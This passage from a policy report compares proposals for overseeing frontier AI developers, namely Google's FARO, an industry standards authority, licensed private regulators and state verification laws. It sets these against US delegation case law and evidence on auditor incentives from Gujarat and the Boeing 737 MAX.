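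INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. This encourages engineers to speak frankly, but people living near a plant can't read what the inspectors found.

### Google's proposal

In June 2026 Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. (Pielemeier and colleagues expand the initials differently, as "Federal AI Regulation Organization".) Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency, possibly the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board, in proportions that Google leaves open. The FARO could pay market salaries, which federal agencies can't, and some of its staff would have clearance to read classified information.

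A developer would deal with it as follows.

1. The developer becomes a member once it has built a frontier model. The threshold would start at 10^26 training operations, until the FARO or a federal institute replaces it with a test of what models can do.
2. It publishes a safety framework and follows it.
3. Each year it hires an outside auditor to check whether it has followed the framework. The auditor sends the report to the FARO confidentially.
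4. Before releasing a materially new model, it attests to the FARO that it has kept to its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
5. Later, when technical standards exist, auditors may also test the models themselves.

The paper discusses enforcing standards and verifying companies' practices before a release, but it doesn't say what would happen if an attestation were false, and it gives neither the FARO nor the agency an express power to stop a release. Pielemeier and colleagues describe the scheme as "certification rather than a discretionary government power to block". Developers had good reason to prefer fixed criteria to an official's discretion after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that same month, but fixed criteria can also lead to a refusal, as they do when a car fails its crash test. Under Google's proposal, Larch, the invented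 company from earlier, could publish its model's weights the day after attesting, and the auditor might not arrive for months.

Google lists FINRA, the state bar associations and the American Medical Association among the precedents for the FARO, and says they all write and enforce binding rules for their members. The American Medical Association is a poor example because doctors can practise without joining it and are licensed by state boards. A FARO modelled on it would have little power over a developer that chose not to join.

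Tech Policy Press objects that Google's plan also helps define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while existing law, with some amendments, would cover ordinary uses. That division is reasonable for a body that decides about releases, since most harms chatbots do to teenagers don't depend on whether the model is at the frontier. It would be less reasonable if Congress created the FARO and then assumed it had dealt with AI.

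Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for more than his employer had. In a personal essay in July, he called for a body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. He wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the body could attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, Fortune (2026) reported, and even David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation.

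### A standards authority without a supervisor

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to adopt the idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Thomas adds that the regulator would have reported to the SEC. The draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li Jia's Chinese summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who days later did much to bring about the looser White House accord. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

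The three companies now plan to set up a standards body without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has set out its enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

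The Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft in 2023, already has a similar purpose. It publishes good practice and helps its members share information about threats, but it can't test a model against the developer's wishes or delay a launch. According to Li, the new authority is meant to have more power to carry out its standards, but its planners haven't decided whether it would test models directly or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Li also quotes a sceptic who had worked with the forum and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

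| Body | Who pays | Can a company stay out? | Public supervisor | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms | Not if it deals with the public | SEC | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Only by losing its insurance | None, but a federal agency licenses the same plants | Bad grades, dearer insurance |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Yes | None | None |
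| Google's FARO | Industry | Apparently not | A federal agency | Not specified |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Yes, unless a law changes this | None | Not decided |

Without the SEC, FINRA would be an association that brokers could leave. The comparison to FINRA makes the planned authority look respectable, but the authority lacks the supervision and compulsory membership that make FINRA's rules binding.

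### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed instead that governments license several private regulators, which would compete for developers' business.

1. The government sets a target for results, such as how often a model may help a tester break into a hospital's network.
2. A private organisation applies for a licence by showing that its methods would achieve the target.
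3. The law requires every developer to hire a licensed regulator.
4. Each developer chooses one, pays it and follows its rules. It may later switch to another.
5. The government checks whether each regulator's clients are meeting the target, and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients aren't.

Elected politicians would thus decide how much risk to accept, and specialists would work out how to stay below that level. This answers the complaint that European standards leave engineers making decisions about values. It also gives private regulators a reason to invest in better tests, since one that found a faster or cheaper way to meet the target would win clients.

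A regulator can also win clients by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and three colleagues, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. An AI developer would have much more influence over its regulator than a motorist has over a testing station, because a regulator with five clients puts a fifth of its income at risk if it fails one of them.

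Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. The threat works only if the government is likely enough to notice leniency. For example, a regulator that would earn an extra $10 million a year by being lenient, and whose licence is worth $50 million, will stay strict only if leniency carries more than a 20% chance each year of losing the licence. With car emissions, officials can reach that figure by retesting cars. But if leniency leads to a visible catastrophe only once in fifty years, an official who waits for bad results has a 2% chance of catching it in any given year, so the regulator profits from being lenient.

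For the most serious dangers, then, the government would have to check the regulators' tests directly. It would need many of the experts the scheme was supposed to let it do without, though fewer than if it tested every model itself.

### Verifiers in state law

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as something close to this proposal. The attorney general would have licensed private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the successive texts. At first, certification was an "affirmative defense", so a developer that proved it had a certificate could defeat a claim for injury or property damage. In a later version, certification created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Legislators eventually dropped the protection.

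Governor Newsom signed a much milder law on 9 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

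Removing the legal protection was wise, because a hospital that had suffered an attack might otherwise have lost its case over a certificate carelessly issued by a company it had never dealt with. But the protection was also developers' main reason to take part. The law now regulates verifiers more than developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the law as the first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

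From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law each year, and violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor checks compliance with a disclosure law, but doesn't decide whether a model is safe to release.

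Other legislatures are still considering the idea. In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed a law that tells a state commission to evaluate a framework for verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes them. An earlier text considered by the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had a state agency license these organisations. A bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) would add third-party verification to that state's law. In Congress, two members have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act" that comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. Under the draft, DLA Piper (2026) explains, the federal government would license and oversee the verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to retain one.

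### What the Constitution allows

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give a private body. In 1935 Congress let the producers of two thirds of the nation's coal, together with representatives of a majority of miners, fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs.

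Congress tried again with a law that left much of the work to the industry but gave the decision to a public body. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

A long dispute over Amtrak, the passenger railway, also raised the issue of whether a company may fairly regulate its competitors. A 2008 law told Amtrak and a federal agency to write joint punctuality standards, which affected the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses. If the two couldn't agree, an arbitrator could decide. In 2013 an appeals court struck down the arrangement because it regarded Amtrak as private. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, since the government owns most of Amtrak's stock and chooses most of its board. The appeals court then ruled against Amtrak again, this time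 because a for-profit company may not regulate its competitors. In 2018 it allowed the standards once the arbitration clause was removed, because Amtrak could then set no standards without the agency's agreement.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set the charge that telecoms companies pay. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The company advises and does the arithmetic, but the commission can revise its figures and remains responsible for the result.

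The cases suggest that a private body may draft rules, run tests and recommend decisions, as long as it answers to a public body that can overrule it. Judges still disagree about how closely the public body must supervise it, as recent litigation over horse racing shows.

In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of safety and doping rules at racetracks, under the Federal Trade Commission. One appeals court struck down this arrangement in 2022 because the commission could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress quickly gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but objected that the authority could still investigate and penalise people without the commission's control. Two other appeals courts thought the commission's power to review penalties afterwards was enough. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider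 in light of *Consumers' Research*.

Even FINRA's powers are in some doubt. It tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have removed the firm before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling the firm before SEC review, reasoning that this would let a private body put the firm out of business on its own. The court let FINRA's hearing go ahead.

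### Google's proposal under that rule

The FARO would satisfy the rule in outline, because Google accepts federal supervision and an "ultimate veto", but the details need work. After the horse-racing cases, a cautious Congress would let the agency rewrite the FARO's rules as well as veto them. Thomas proposes that the agency approve every rule, and that it have the power to demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's is inadequate. This would also stop the industry from writing one set of weak rules and doing nothing more.

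*Carter Coal* and the Amtrak rulings are relevant to who controls the board. If employees of Google and OpenAI could outvote everyone else on a rule that Meta or Cohere had to follow, the excluded companies would have much the same complaint as the coal producers. Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats.

Google hasn't asked for the FARO to have the power to stop a release. If Congress did grant that power, Alpine's case suggests that a developer should get a government review before a ban takes effect. That review could be too slow when the developer is about to publish weights. The simplest solution is for the supervising agency to issue emergency orders itself, on the FARO's advice.

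Close supervision would expose the FARO to political pressure. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so whichever agency supervises the FARO will follow the White House. He values the private board partly because the president couldn't remove its members. To prevent the supervisor from taking over, he would limit the subjects on which it can edit rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes. Those limits would have helped in June, when Anthropic received an order without stated reasons. But a board that neither the president nor voters can remove is also harder for the public to correct, and its independent majority would have to do much of that correcting.

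Congress has delegated no power to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so the authority raises no delegation problem, but it also can't bind companies that don't join. Li reports that its planners don't expect to cover Meta or most open-source developers at first. The authority may also conflict with competition law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Thomas thinks Congress should exempt cooperation on safety, and that the president could meanwhile sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which competes with the large American laboratories, has already accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His suspicion would still be justified if three companies wrote a rule for the whole market.

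### Auditors who work for the companies they audit

Nearly all these plans depend on outside auditors, and in most of them the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors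 earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, which are soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they visited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

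Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest people. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The fixed fee was also higher than most factories had been paying, so auditors could afford to work carefully.

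Lenient audits are harder to expose in AI than in factory pollution. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the soot in a chimney again, but evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model would help someone attack a hospital. Random assignment of auditors would also help less, because few organisations can test a frontier model at all. Developers have more reason to want a lenient audit too, since far more money depends on a launch than on a Gujarati dye factory's soot reading.

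### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification can fail even when the certifiers are loyal, competent and salaried. For example, Boeing employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and this software contributed to both crashes.

A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Later in 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose to represent the agency and prohibited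 managers from interfering with them.

The FAA had legal authority over Boeing and could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it lacked the facts. A supervisor that learns about a product only through the manufacturer's employees can approve something dangerous even if it has full legal authority.

Google's attestations would have this weakness, because the people signing them would work for the developer and the FARO would have no test results of its own. Thomas's plan also relies on "safety officers" inside each company, but the regulator could license them. An officer who refused to approve a model would then have a credential that other employers recognise, and one who approved a model dishonestly could lose it. The regulator's own staff would also test models, including those that developers use only internally.

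### Which remedies the AI proposals adopt

Anthropic's framework, with its randomly assigned evaluators and common fund, comes closest to the Gujarat reforms. Pielemeier and colleagues found that, of the five companies' proposals, it gave the most detail on how to keep assessors independent. Thomas proposes funding the whole regulator through a charge on companies that rent out computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

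California's law lets the developer pay the verifier at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This stops the crudest kind of bribe, but a verifier can still hope for repeat business from a satisfied client, which was the main problem in Gujarat. In Illinois the developer also hires its own auditor, although DLA Piper notes that the law has provisions on the auditor's independence, experience and access to all necessary materials.

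Google's plan would give auditors less information. They would see "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as the summaries that developers publish about their models, and the developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report. Allowing corrections is sensible, since the aim is a safer model. The restriction on documents is harder to defend, because an auditor who reads only what the company has written can't discover what it left out. The auditors that companies promised to engage under the White House accord may face similar limits, because the accord doesn't specify what they can see.

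Repeat testing has had the least attention, though in Gujarat it allowed the researchers to reward accuracy. California's agency must have procedures for suspending a verifier that misrepresents its findings, but the law doesn't require anyone to redo a sample of the tests. CAISI could do this for frontier models, since it has experience testing them and takes no fees from developers. It would need the right to examine a model without the developer's permission.
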